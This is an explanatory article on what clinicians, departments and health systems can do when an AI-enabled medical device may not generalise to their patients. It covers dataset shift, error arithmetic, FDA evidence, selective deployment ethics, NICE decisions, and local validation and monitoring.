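# What clinicians can do when an AI device may not work on their patients: withhold it, check it, or trust it less

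## Why a device that passed its tests may fail on a new patient

An AI-enabled medical device uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, predict or treat disease, and is regulated as scanners and pacemakers are. Most of these devices read images. For example, a device may mark a suspicious patch on a mammogram or estimate a person's six-year risk of lung cancer from a single chest scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes an *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* of those it has authorised. The list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because the list leaves out an authorised device until its decision summary appears.

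A device can do well in its maker's tests and then do worse at a hospital that supplied none of the test data, or on one patient whose scan looks unlike anything in that data. Kev Coleman's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in May 2026 by Paragon Health Institute, a policy think tank, lists three options for a clinician who suspects this: forgo the device, require further validation of its output for that patient, or use the output with less confidence. The paper spends about a line on each. Most of it argues for Digital Similarity Analysis, a tool that does not yet exist and would warn a physician when a patient's image is an outlier, and for keeping such tools voluntary. The three options do not depend on either argument, and they are available to a whole hospital as well as to a single physician.

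### How a device learns, and what it learns by accident

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and types in the settings, such as the sales-tax rate in a shop's till. Many image-reading devices use a neural network, a program that can have hundreds of thousands of settings or more, called parameters, which an algorithm sets from examples.

The developer trains the program on images whose correct reading is already known. To the program, a greyscale image of 500 by 500 pixels is a grid of 250,000 numbers. A much smaller grid, the kernel, slides across it and detects edges and textures. Later layers combine these into larger structures, and the last layer outputs a number, such as the probability of cancer. An algorithm measures the gap between that number and the right answer. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the gap (backpropagation),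 then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that narrows it (gradient descent). Each parameter w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the gap and η, the learning rate, is kept small so that no single image changes w much. The algorithm repeats this for every training image, often several times. The developer then tests the finished network on images not used in training, and "passing its tests" usually means scoring well on those.

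*Generalisation* means that a device performs on new patients as well as it did in those tests. Training aims for this only indirectly, by reducing a network's errors on the training images. The network can reduce those errors by fitting the images' peculiarities too closely, which engineers call overfitting, or by picking up a signal that has nothing to do with the disease. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) collected several cases in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. One skin-cancer algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, because rulers tended to appear with cancers in its training data. A pneumonia detector had learned to associate portable x-ray machines with pneumonia. A hip-fracture detector used the scanner model and whether someone had marked the scan urgent.

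Ordinary testing can miss all of these problems. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the ruler and the portable machine predict disease there too, so a device that relies on them still scores well. A harder test would use images from institutions that contributed nothing to the training. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 published studies of imaging algorithms, only 6% of which had run such a test. That figure is at least seven years old, but many of the devices in use are based on methods from that period.

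### What changes from one hospital to the next

Engineers use the term *dataset shift* for any difference between the data used to develop a device and the data it now receives, whether in patients, equipment or practice. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, has a long table of examples, sorted by cause.

Some failures come from a change of patients and setting. A model that predicts rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where it was developed, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at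 several hospitals across China.

Equipment and technique matter even when the patients are alike. When researchers compared patients matched on scanner and similar variables, the hip-fracture detector's performance dropped significantly, so a new scanner could have made it fail. A melanoma classifier's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. Coleman adds that the angle at which a sonographer holds the ultrasound beam changes the measured thickness of the heart wall.

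Devices that read health records can fail when the way data is recorded or tests are ordered changes. One model predicted deaths in intensive care well until the data-management software was replaced. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, and the model's accuracy fell at once. Changing how the data was fed into the model fixed the problem. Another model relied on doctors' ordering habits. For up to 86% of laboratory tests, when the doctor ordered the test mattered more to the prediction than the result. If a hospital bundled the same tests into a routine order, its patients' risk scores would rise even if none of them had become sicker.

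Researchers wrote up most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how devices fail but not how often. Kelly and colleagues, who all worked at Google Health or DeepMind, expected image classification to be less affected than prediction from patient records, because developers can gather large and varied image collections from many centres. That seems reasonable for the average patient but is less reassuring for a single patient. Coleman argues that a training set can include every age group and both sexes and still consist of images that look much alike, so that a person with unusual anatomy is an outlier even though their group is well represented. Coleman bases this argument on how networks extract features, offers no measurements, and grants that an outlier image does not necessarily lead to a wrong output.

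### Counting the errors

Two numbers describe how accurately a device flags patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag.

In this invented example, a device detects a disease that 10% of patients have. In its tests, its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90. If it fails to transfer to a new hospital, both fall to 0.60, a severe failure that leaves it little better than a coin toss. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy, and the errors are as follows:

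| Per 1,000 patients | Performs as in its tests | Fails to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 360 |
| Healthy and left unflagged | 810 | 540 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The failure adds 30 missed patients and 270 false alarms. The last two rows matter most to a clinician, who sees the device's output and wants to know whether the patient is ill. Before any test, each patient has a 10% chance of being ill. A flag from the working device raises that to 50%, and no flag lowers it to about 1%. With the failed device, the chance is 14% after a flag and 7% without one, so either result gives the clinician very little information.

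The share of flagged patients who are ill is the *positive predictive value*, and the share of unflagged patients who are healthy is the *negative predictive value*. Both depend on how common the disease is, so values measured in one place may not hold in another. If the working device is moved to a clinic where only 1% of patients are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.90, then out of 1,000 patients it flags 9 of the 10 ill ones and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 8% of its flags are right. Although the device itself hasn't changed, a physician used to the first clinic would be wrong to trust a flag as much as before.

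Real failures seldom affect sensitivity and specificity as evenly as the invented one. Many devices compute a score and flag every patient above a fixed cut-off, so a shift that raises all scores slightly can preserve sensitivity but sharply reduce specificity. Kelly and colleagues report that the specificity of an algorithm for detecting abnormal chest radiographs ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets at one fixed cut-off.

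If a device reports a percentage risk rather than a flag, its calibration also matters. *Calibration* is how closely the stated risks match how often the event occurs. If the device is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the event. Calibration can worsen even while the device still ranks patients in the right order. Finlayson and colleagues describe a cardiovascular risk model whose predictions drifted away from patients' actual outcomes, most likely because doctors had begun to prescribe statins widely. A clinician who treats everyone above a certain percentage would then treat too many or too few people.

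### What authorisation shows

A regulator authorises a device for an *intended use*, meaning particular patients, a setting and a purpose. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA as saying that the listed devices passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which the FDA says considers whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Authorisation is therefore evidence that a device works for the kind of patient named on its label, but the FDA does not test the device on the scanners and patients of each hospital that later buys it.

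The evidence behind an authorisation can also be thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 were authorised through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised but does not necessarily require clinical testing. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for 180 (20%).

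Reported studies are often hard to use. Of the 505 reported studies, about half had no stated design, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. Only 145 gave results by sex and 117 by age. Sensitivity, which a buyer would want to know, was public for 183. Windecker and colleagues could count only what the FDA had published. Manufacturers may hold more data, but a hospital judging whether a device suits its patients mostly has the same FDA documents to go on.

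Evidence that a device benefits patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. Three is better read as a minimum, because the team found trials through registry links in the FDA's own summaries and would have missed any trial without one. Windecker and colleagues had counted 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies on an earlier, shorter list. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices in ways it does not publish.

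The closest available evidence on whether poorly validated devices have more problems comes from recalls, in which the manufacturer corrects a product or takes it off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. The odds of any recall were nearly three times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of manufacturer, year and specialty. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation. These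 averages must cover only recalled devices, because 182 recalls spread over all 950 would come to about 0.2 each. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence of the same pattern in the 903 devices that Windecker's team had catalogued. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose documents were unclear. Much of the gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences between devices. The hazard of recall for devices with unclear documents was 1.39 times that for devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval, 0.84 to 3.52, included no difference. The gap was much larger between devices with and without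 hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone.

Recall is a crude proxy for failure to generalise. Some recalls in Lee's count concerned physical or biochemical hazards. A device that works at most hospitals but misses patients at one may never be recalled, because nobody at that hospital has compared its output with the truth. The recall studies give a buyer a reason to prefer a device with a published study, but are almost no help to a clinician judging whether the device will work on a particular patient.

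### Who does the choosing

People who doubt a device face different decisions depending on their role. A health system decides whether to buy the device and whether to keep paying for it. A department configures it, which may mean setting the cut-off and choosing which scanners feed it and who sees its output. A clinician has to judge one result for one patient. Finlayson and colleagues divide the work along similar lines. They propose that a governance committee compare the hospital's scanners with those the model was built for, consider running the model without showing its output before launch, and monitor its accuracy afterwards. Frontline clinicians would report outputs that have stopped making sense.

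Coleman wrote the three options for the clinician, and each takes a different form when a department or health system applies it. A physician can withhold a device by not using it for one patient, a department might exclude only the images from one old machine, and a health system can decline to buy the device. A check can be a second radiologist's reading of one scan or a trial on several hundred local patients. A physician can privately decide to trust the device less, or a whole department can receive written instructions to do so.

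The department and the physician also see different evidence. A department that runs the invented device on 1,000 patients should expect about 180 flags, so it has good reason to investigate if it gets 420. A physician with one flagged scan sees the same flag whether or not the device works, but the patient's chance of being ill is one in two if it works and one in seven if it has failed.

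## The case for withholding the device

When a doctor withholds an AI device, the patient gets the care that was usual before the device arrived. A radiologist reads the scan unaided, or a dermatologist examines the mole. Those doctors make mistakes too, so the case for withholding depends on whether they make fewer mistakes than a device that may have failed.

Suppose that doctors at the invented device's new hospital have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 without it. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, they miss 20 ill patients and raise 180 false alarms. If they simply follow the device's output, they will miss 10 if it works and 40 if it has failed. If p is the chance that it has failed, using it changes the expected number of missed patients by 20p − 10(1 − p), which is zero when p is one third. The threshold is the same for false alarms, because a working device prevents 90 and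 a failed one adds 180. The hospital should therefore withhold the device if it puts the chance of failure above one in three, however it weighs a missed patient against a false alarm.

That threshold depends on the quality of usual care. If the doctors' own sensitivity and specificity were 0.70, a working device would lead to 20 fewer missed patients and a failed device would lead to 10 more, so withholding would make sense only if the chance of failure were above two in three. Withholding is easier to defend in a hospital with good specialists than where patients would otherwise see no specialist.

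### Withholding it from everyone

A health system can withhold a device from all its patients by declining to buy it or by switching off one it already uses, as one hospital did with a model that warned of sepsis. The argument for declining is that a device should be shown to work before a health system buys it. Patients lose nothing they were already getting, and the system can still buy the device later if better evidence appears.

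Many AI devices reach the market without a reported clinical study, so public evidence seldom rules out that a device will fail on a clinician's patients. A device that misreads one kind of scan also affects the patients of every doctor who relies on it, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a doctor who habitually makes the same mistake affects only their own patients, and a colleague may notice.

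Withholding the device can also harm patients. If the hypothetical device works, doctors miss 10 more ill patients in every 1,000 without it. A hospital that waits for proof may wait indefinitely unless someone runs a study. Withholding the device from everyone makes most sense as a short measure while a study is under way, or when the device could improve only slightly on usual care.

### Withholding it from one group

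A device may work well for most patients and badly for a recognisable minority. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three ways a developer can respond. *Delayed deployment* holds the device back until it works for every group. *Expedited deployment* releases it to everyone once it works for most people. *Selective deployment* releases it for groups in whom it performs well and withholds it from those in whom it is likely to perform poorly or unpredictably.

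Suppose the invented device works for a group of 800 patients and fails for a group of 200. One patient in ten is ill in each group, and doctors working without the device are equally accurate in both.

| Per 1,000 patients | Missed in the larger group | Missed in the smaller group | Missed in total | False alarms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed: nobody gets the device | 16 | 4 | 20 | 180 |
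| Expedited: everybody gets it | 8 | 8 | 16 | 144 |
| Selective: only the larger group gets it | 8 | 4 | 12 | 108 |

A hospital that looked only at totals would prefer expedited deployment to delayed deployment, and might not notice that this choice had doubled the number of missed patients in the smaller group. Selective deployment produces the fewest errors and leaves neither group worse off than under usual care.

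Vandersluis and Savulescu's less contentious case is a breast cancer model that excludes men. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used the records of almost a million women to predict how patients would fare under different treatments. Only one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women who do, men rarely appear in the clinical trials, and their hormones differ, so doctors cannot easily apply findings from women to them. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the exclusion because men still get the care they had before, while extending the model to them with sparse data could have given them wrong prognoses and made the predictions for women worse. Withholding the model from women would have made women worse off without helping any men, which philosophers call levelling down.

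Their harder case is DermAssist, a smartphone app from Google that helps people identify skin conditions, including melanoma. In results that Google scientists published in 2020, the underlying algorithm did about as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. Google released the app in Europe in 2021 to users of every skin tone. However, 46 of the 16,530 training samples and one of the 4,146 validation samples came from people with the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, the standard classification. The algorithm covered 26 conditions, so many had no example on the darkest skin in either set.

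Google indicated that it had gathered more data before the launch, but there was no prospective trial of the app and no public information on its performance in real use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask whether, if the app helped light-skinned people and harmed dark-skinned people, Google should have offered it only to light-skinned people or withheld it from everyone.

### Whether past injustice changes the answer

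Melanoma is rare in dark-skinned people, as breast cancer is in men, with about 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one. But rarity only partly explains why data on dark-skinned patients is missing. They have also had less access to health care, and research abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments gave them reason to avoid medical studies. Withholding a useful device from them because of the missing data could disadvantage them further.

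Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that some exclusions have a scientific cause. A hospital that turned dark-skinned people away from its emergency room could end the injustice by changing its policy, but a policy change cannot produce an accurate melanoma algorithm when nobody has the data to build one. They admit that this distinction is blurred, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect it. Google, which they describe as a $1.5 trillion company, could presumably have paid for more. They set this problem aside by assuming that money cannot quickly remove the obstacles to getting the data. Much of their argument depends on that assumption, because a developer would have far less excuse for releasing the device to one group first if a year of well-funded work would fill the gap.

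They also argue that anyone who would keep the app from light-skinned patients until it served everybody should, for consistency, keep the Cambridge model from tens of thousands of women until it worked for men too. One could object that men as a group have not suffered historic injustice. They reply that men of African descent have, and are more likely than white men to get breast cancer, yet few people would deny women the model on those men's account. This defeats the view that equality must always come first, but it doesn't show how long a delay would be fair. On that question they draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off but allows large enough benefits to others to outweigh them. They grant that a large enough benefit from DermAssist to light-skinned patients is "postulated, but not proven".

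Their procedure for choosing comes down to these questions, asked in order:

1. Would the device do the underrepresented group more harm than good? If not, release it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group.
2. If it would harm them, can staff or software reliably tell who belongs to the group? If not, delay the device for everyone until it works reasonably well for that group too.
3. If they can, is there a sound scientific reason for the missing data, and can the excluded patients get good care without the device? If so, release it selectively, explain the exclusion openly and collect the missing data urgently. If not, the case for selective release is much weaker, especially when the group has suffered discrimination.

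A device can be less accurate for a group and still help it. Suppose that in the smaller group of 200, the invented device had a sensitivity of 0.90 but a specificity of only 0.50. It would miss 2 of the 20 ill patients, where unaided doctors miss 4, and raise 90 false alarms instead of 36. That is 27 extra false alarms for each additional illness found. If a false alarm means a short visit to a dermatologist and a miss means an untreated melanoma, many patients would accept the extra false alarms, and excluding them would be a mistake. Vandersluis and Savulescu think DermAssist may be like this, with cut-offs that send many dark-skinned users to a specialist unnecessarily. But they had said earlier that too little information was public to judge whether the app helped or harmed those users.

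Vandersluis and Savulescu also call for supporting excluded patients through easier and subsidised access to clinicians, better training in diagnosing diverse patients, and perhaps more sensitive testing for understudied groups, though such testing would produce more false alarms. Their defence of selective deployment holds only if excluded patients' care does not get worse. It easily could if a hospital adopts a device in order to employ fewer radiologists, because the patients who still need a radiologist may then wait longer.

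### Doubts about the evidence for each group

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, contrast selective deployment with "equitable deployment", which would require a device to perform equally well across groups before anyone used it. Their main objection to selective deployment is that developers rarely know how well a device works for any group. Performance figures come from the development stage, when conditions most favour the device. They argue that if it fails some patients even then, there is reason to doubt its results in everyone else.

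They also want to know why performance differs between groups. A disease may present differently in men and women, which can justify separate models. But if accuracy differs by race for a disease that race should not affect, the network may have learned from unequal care or from the way hospitals record data. It could then do worse at another hospital, even for the group it had seemed to work well for.

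In the invented example, selective deployment led to 12 missed patients instead of 20 because the device's sensitivity in the larger group was 0.90. If it turned out to be 0.80, the hospital would miss 20 patients again, and it would have excluded a fifth of its patients from a device that found no more illness than its own doctors. Yet equitable deployment depends on the same doubtful figures, because a developer has to measure performance in each group to show that it is equal. A device can also be equally poor for everyone. Gallifant and colleagues recommend running a device silently on live cases before it affects care, whichever policy a hospital prefers. Their objection is therefore a good reason to withhold a device until such a trial is done, but not until every group gets identical results.

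### Withholding it from one patient

In the Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman objects to sorting patients by demographic label at all. A patient from an underrepresented group whose scan resembles the training data would lose a device that works, while a patient from a well-represented group whose scan is unusual would get one that may fail. Coleman would keep selective deployment but decide image by image whether to use the device.

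Now suppose that the device still fails for 200 of the 1,000 patients, but only 100 of them are in the smaller group and the other 100 are in the larger one. Withholding the device from the smaller group leaves 15 missed patients, compared with 16 if everyone gets it and 12 if the hospital could withhold it from exactly the 200 patients it fails. Using the demographic label therefore achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. Demographic labels will predict failure better where biology differs sharply between groups, as it does in breast cancer.

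Vandersluis and Savulescu accept part of this. They note that underrepresented groups can overlap and need not follow the usual boundaries of race or sex. Some people are so unusual that there could never be enough people like them to study. The main danger for them is that a hospital uses the device without realising that it does not work on them.

A physician can withhold the device from one such patient and have a radiologist read the scan without it, perhaps with help from a colleague or a different kind of scan, while every other patient keeps the device. If the device has failed, the patient gives up very little, because its output would barely have changed the estimated chance of illness. But the physician needs a reason to suspect this patient's scan in particular. With the invented numbers, a warning that a scan is unusual would justify withholding only if the device failed on more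 than a third of the patients whose scans triggered it. The device may read many unusual scans correctly, and doctors may also work differently when a device abstains.

### Children and devices built for adults

Paediatricians constantly face the question of selective deployment because developers build most devices for adults. Using these devices on children can carry a large risk. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) describes an algorithm for assessing thyroid nodules that was developed in adults and had a specificity of 36% in children. It would wrongly flag 64 of every 100 children with harmless nodules.

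Device labels often give doctors little guidance about age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the intended-use statements of the AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Of 952 entries, 42 (4.4%) specified ages under 18, and only five distinct devices were exclusively for children. Another 102 (10.7%) had a general label such as "all ages", and 565 (59%) did not mention age. Six of the 42 with specific ages listed a registered trial that would let a doctor check whether the device's studies had included children, but none with a general label did. The FDA's labelling rules for devices contain no instructions about age.

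An earlier count, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* by Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), examined the devices listed by March 2024. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, 17% of the 876 had labels for use in children, 33% were for adults only and 50% did not refer to children. Most of the gap between 17% and 4.4% probably comes from the general labels, since Zapotoczny's two categories add up to about 15%.

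A paediatric hospital that used only devices labelled for specific childhood ages would give up more than nine in ten devices on the list. It would lose nothing by giving up some of them, because many conditions that devices detect are rare in children. For others, it would have to weigh an unmeasured risk to children against a benefit that adults already get. A doctor who uses an adult device on a child outside its label also faces legal questions that do not arise with an adult.

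Vandersluis and Savulescu hope that exclusion will be temporary, with excluded patients as "fast followers" who benefit once others have tried the device. Yet Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only seven of 372 companies had extended a device's label to children after first releasing it for adults or with no stated age. They add that medical devices for children in general can lag behind adult versions by as much as a decade. Part of the obstacle is scientific, because networks need many images and doctors limit children's exposure to X-rays. Many AI devices are also only a few years old, so more extensions may follow. Still, the record so far supports Vandersluis and Savulescu's own worry that a company allowed to sell a version for the majority may have little incentive to finish the work for everyone else. They propose that regulators require a suitable plan and check that the company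 carries it out.

### Two decisions by NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, and it has withheld AI tools to different degrees. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (September 2023) covered 13 products that help clinicians read the X-rays of adults referred by a general practitioner. NICE found no evidence on whether the software helps clinicians in this setting identify lung abnormalities more accurately. The software could cause them to miss cancers, or to send people for unnecessary CT scans that would overburden the service. NICE therefore advised against using it for clinical decisions until more evidence was available. Centres that already had the software could keep using it only if a clinician also reviewed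 each X-ray and the centre used it under a formal evaluation.

NICE asked for studies that test more than average accuracy, including whether the software works when good images are hard to get, as in people with scoliosis or morbid obesity, and in groups who might benefit most, such as younger women who do not smoke. NICE last updated the guidance in February 2025.

NICE was less strict about fractures. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows urgent-care services to use four products if the companies gather specified evidence in the meantime and the products have the necessary regulatory approvals. Rayvolve and TechCare Alert are for people of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture are for people aged two and over, so this is also selective deployment by age. pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE* reports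 that the period of evidence gathering is two years and that NICE limited a fifth product to research. At the draft stage, NICE's committee had noted that most of the studies were retrospective and that they did not entirely apply to urgent care in the UK. The guidance is now HealthTech guidance 739, with its recommendations unchanged.

The main weakness of withholding a device from everyone is that nobody may ever produce the missing evidence. The fracture decision avoids this problem. Patients get any benefit sooner, but they also bear the risk that the device works poorly.

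Holding back the chest X-ray tools has proved difficult. In June 2026 the UK government announced, in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, £20 million to extend them to every NHS trust in England by 2029. It called the technology proven and credited it with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for over four million patients. Half of trusts already had a tool, according to Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS*. The article also reported early figures: radiologists now took an average of four days to analyse an X-ray, compared with eight days for the most complex cases before. Because these figures compare an average with the hardest cases, they are weak evidence of how much time the software saves.

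A large trial gives better evidence on speed. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays from five NHS trusts. The software was available throughout, but it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days. On those days the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. A hospital that withheld this function would not have delayed its patients' diagnoses.

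The trial could not show whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers, because they had it on every day of the study. Some of its results suggest that withholding the software altogether could delay some diagnoses. Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the software marked as abnormal. Their median wait for the diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. In some of these cases, the software may have marked something other than the cancer. But when experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the radiologist had disagreed, they found nothing that needed action in 21,511 of them (81%).

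A hospital cannot assume that evidence for one AI chest X-ray tool applies to another. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* summarises a 2026 comparison of commercial tools, which frequently flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often with many more false alarms. A trust that receives money for a chest X-ray tool still has to choose a product, and may have good reason to withhold one while using another.

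## The case for testing the device on local patients first

A hospital that doubts a device can do *local validation*, which means running the device on its own patients and counting the errors. The strongest supporters of local validation hold that neither a certificate nor another hospital's study can replace it, and that hospitals should repeat it for as long as they use the device.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue against relying on external validation, a test on another institution's data. Researchers often choose outside data because it is available, and the patients in it may not resemble those at the hospitals that later buy the model. Many models also depend on how a hospital works, so Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could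 do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that patients and methods of measurement also change over time. A hospital therefore has to test a device more than once.

Local testing probably shouldn't replace external validation entirely, because external validation can weed out a weak product before hundreds of hospitals spend time on it. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on predictive AI, calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, though it agrees that no tool is ever fully validated.

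Professional bodies in the United States now recommend local testing too. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and other organisations, issued joint guidance on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Under the guidance, hospitals should have policies for local validation and monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, lists the practical steps, including asking the vendor for its data on bias, testing on local data and auditing regularly for bias. The guidance is non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI.

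### From old records to a rule for switching off

Local validation usually starts with a retrospective test, in which the hospital runs the device on data from past patients whose diagnoses are known. This is quick and puts nobody at risk. However, the records contain only the illnesses that doctors eventually found, and stored data may be tidier than the data the device receives in routine use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, says that retrospective and local tests should not automatically justify bedside use when predictions will influence care. It recommends a silent trial as an intermediate step.

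In a *silent trial*, the device runs on live cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. The hospital records each output and later compares it with the diagnosis. Unlike a test on old records, the trial shows whether images and test results reach the device complete and on time. Hiding the output also keeps the comparison fair, because a doctor who has seen a flag may order more tests and so find more disease in flagged patients. Staff also need to establish the diagnosis of unflagged patients. If they follow up only flagged patients, they can count false alarms but not the ill patients the device missed.

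After seeing the results, the hospital may adjust the device by moving the cut-off or recalibrating the predicted risks. Suppose only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be ill. The predicted odds are 0.25 and the true odds are 0.11, so the hospital could multiply all predicted odds by 0.44, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 31%. This works if the device overestimates the odds by the same factor at all levels of risk.

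Neither adjustment changes the order in which the device ranks patients, so neither can improve a poor ranking. If the invented device has failed, lowering its cut-off would catch more ill patients but add to its 360 false alarms per 1,000. Youssef and colleagues would go further and retrain the model on data from the silent trial. Retraining is better suited to models that read health records than to most authorised devices. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden told Newsbeast, a Greek news site, that most AI devices are locked after approval and that any improvement requires retraining and fresh validation. After any adjustment, the hospital should test the device again on different patients, because a cut-off tends to perform better on the patients used to choose it than on others.

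After a silent trial, which tests the device alone, clinicians can start to see its output, perhaps in one department at first. This limited launch shows how staff use the device. Even an accurate device may help little if it mostly flags patients whom doctors had already recognised as ill, or if staff are too busy to act on its flags.

Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use, but accuracy is harder to measure after launch. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The way illness is recorded can also change. When the US government introduced new payment codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to Finlayson and colleagues' supplement. A hospital that judged a sepsis model against those codes could have mistaken the change in coding for a change in the model.

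The number of flags is a simpler signal, because counting them requires no diagnosis. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation and investigates anything outside them. Suppose the invented device reads 50 patients a week. It should flag about 9 of them if it works and 21 if it has failed. If the hospital paused the device after any week with 18 or more flags, it would pause a working device by chance about once in ten years and would have an 84% chance of catching the failure in its first week. The hospital would also need a lower limit, since some failures reduce the number of flags. An outbreak of the disease would also raise the count, so the hospital would need to investigate a pause before concluding that the device had failed.

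If clinicians agree on the rule beforehand, nobody has to argue for switching off a device that colleagues have come to like. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet have built a framework called AEGIS, which Newsbeast described in October 2026. It applies preset rules to each new version of a model and recommends approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It also has a separate alarm for the version already in use. The researchers tested AEGIS on historical intensive-care records and on brain scans, so its effect in a working hospital is still unknown.

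### How many patients a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of ill patients in the test. With n ill patients and a true sensitivity s, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05, a hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 139 ill patients.

If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital would have to test about 1,390 patients to find 139 who are ill. Roughly 1,250 of those tested would be healthy, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.02. Estimating sensitivity as precisely for a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients would require 139 ill patients from that subgroup, and the hospital would have to test about 27,800 patients to find them. At 50 patients a week, the whole-hospital estimate would take about 28 weeks and the subgroup estimate more than ten years.

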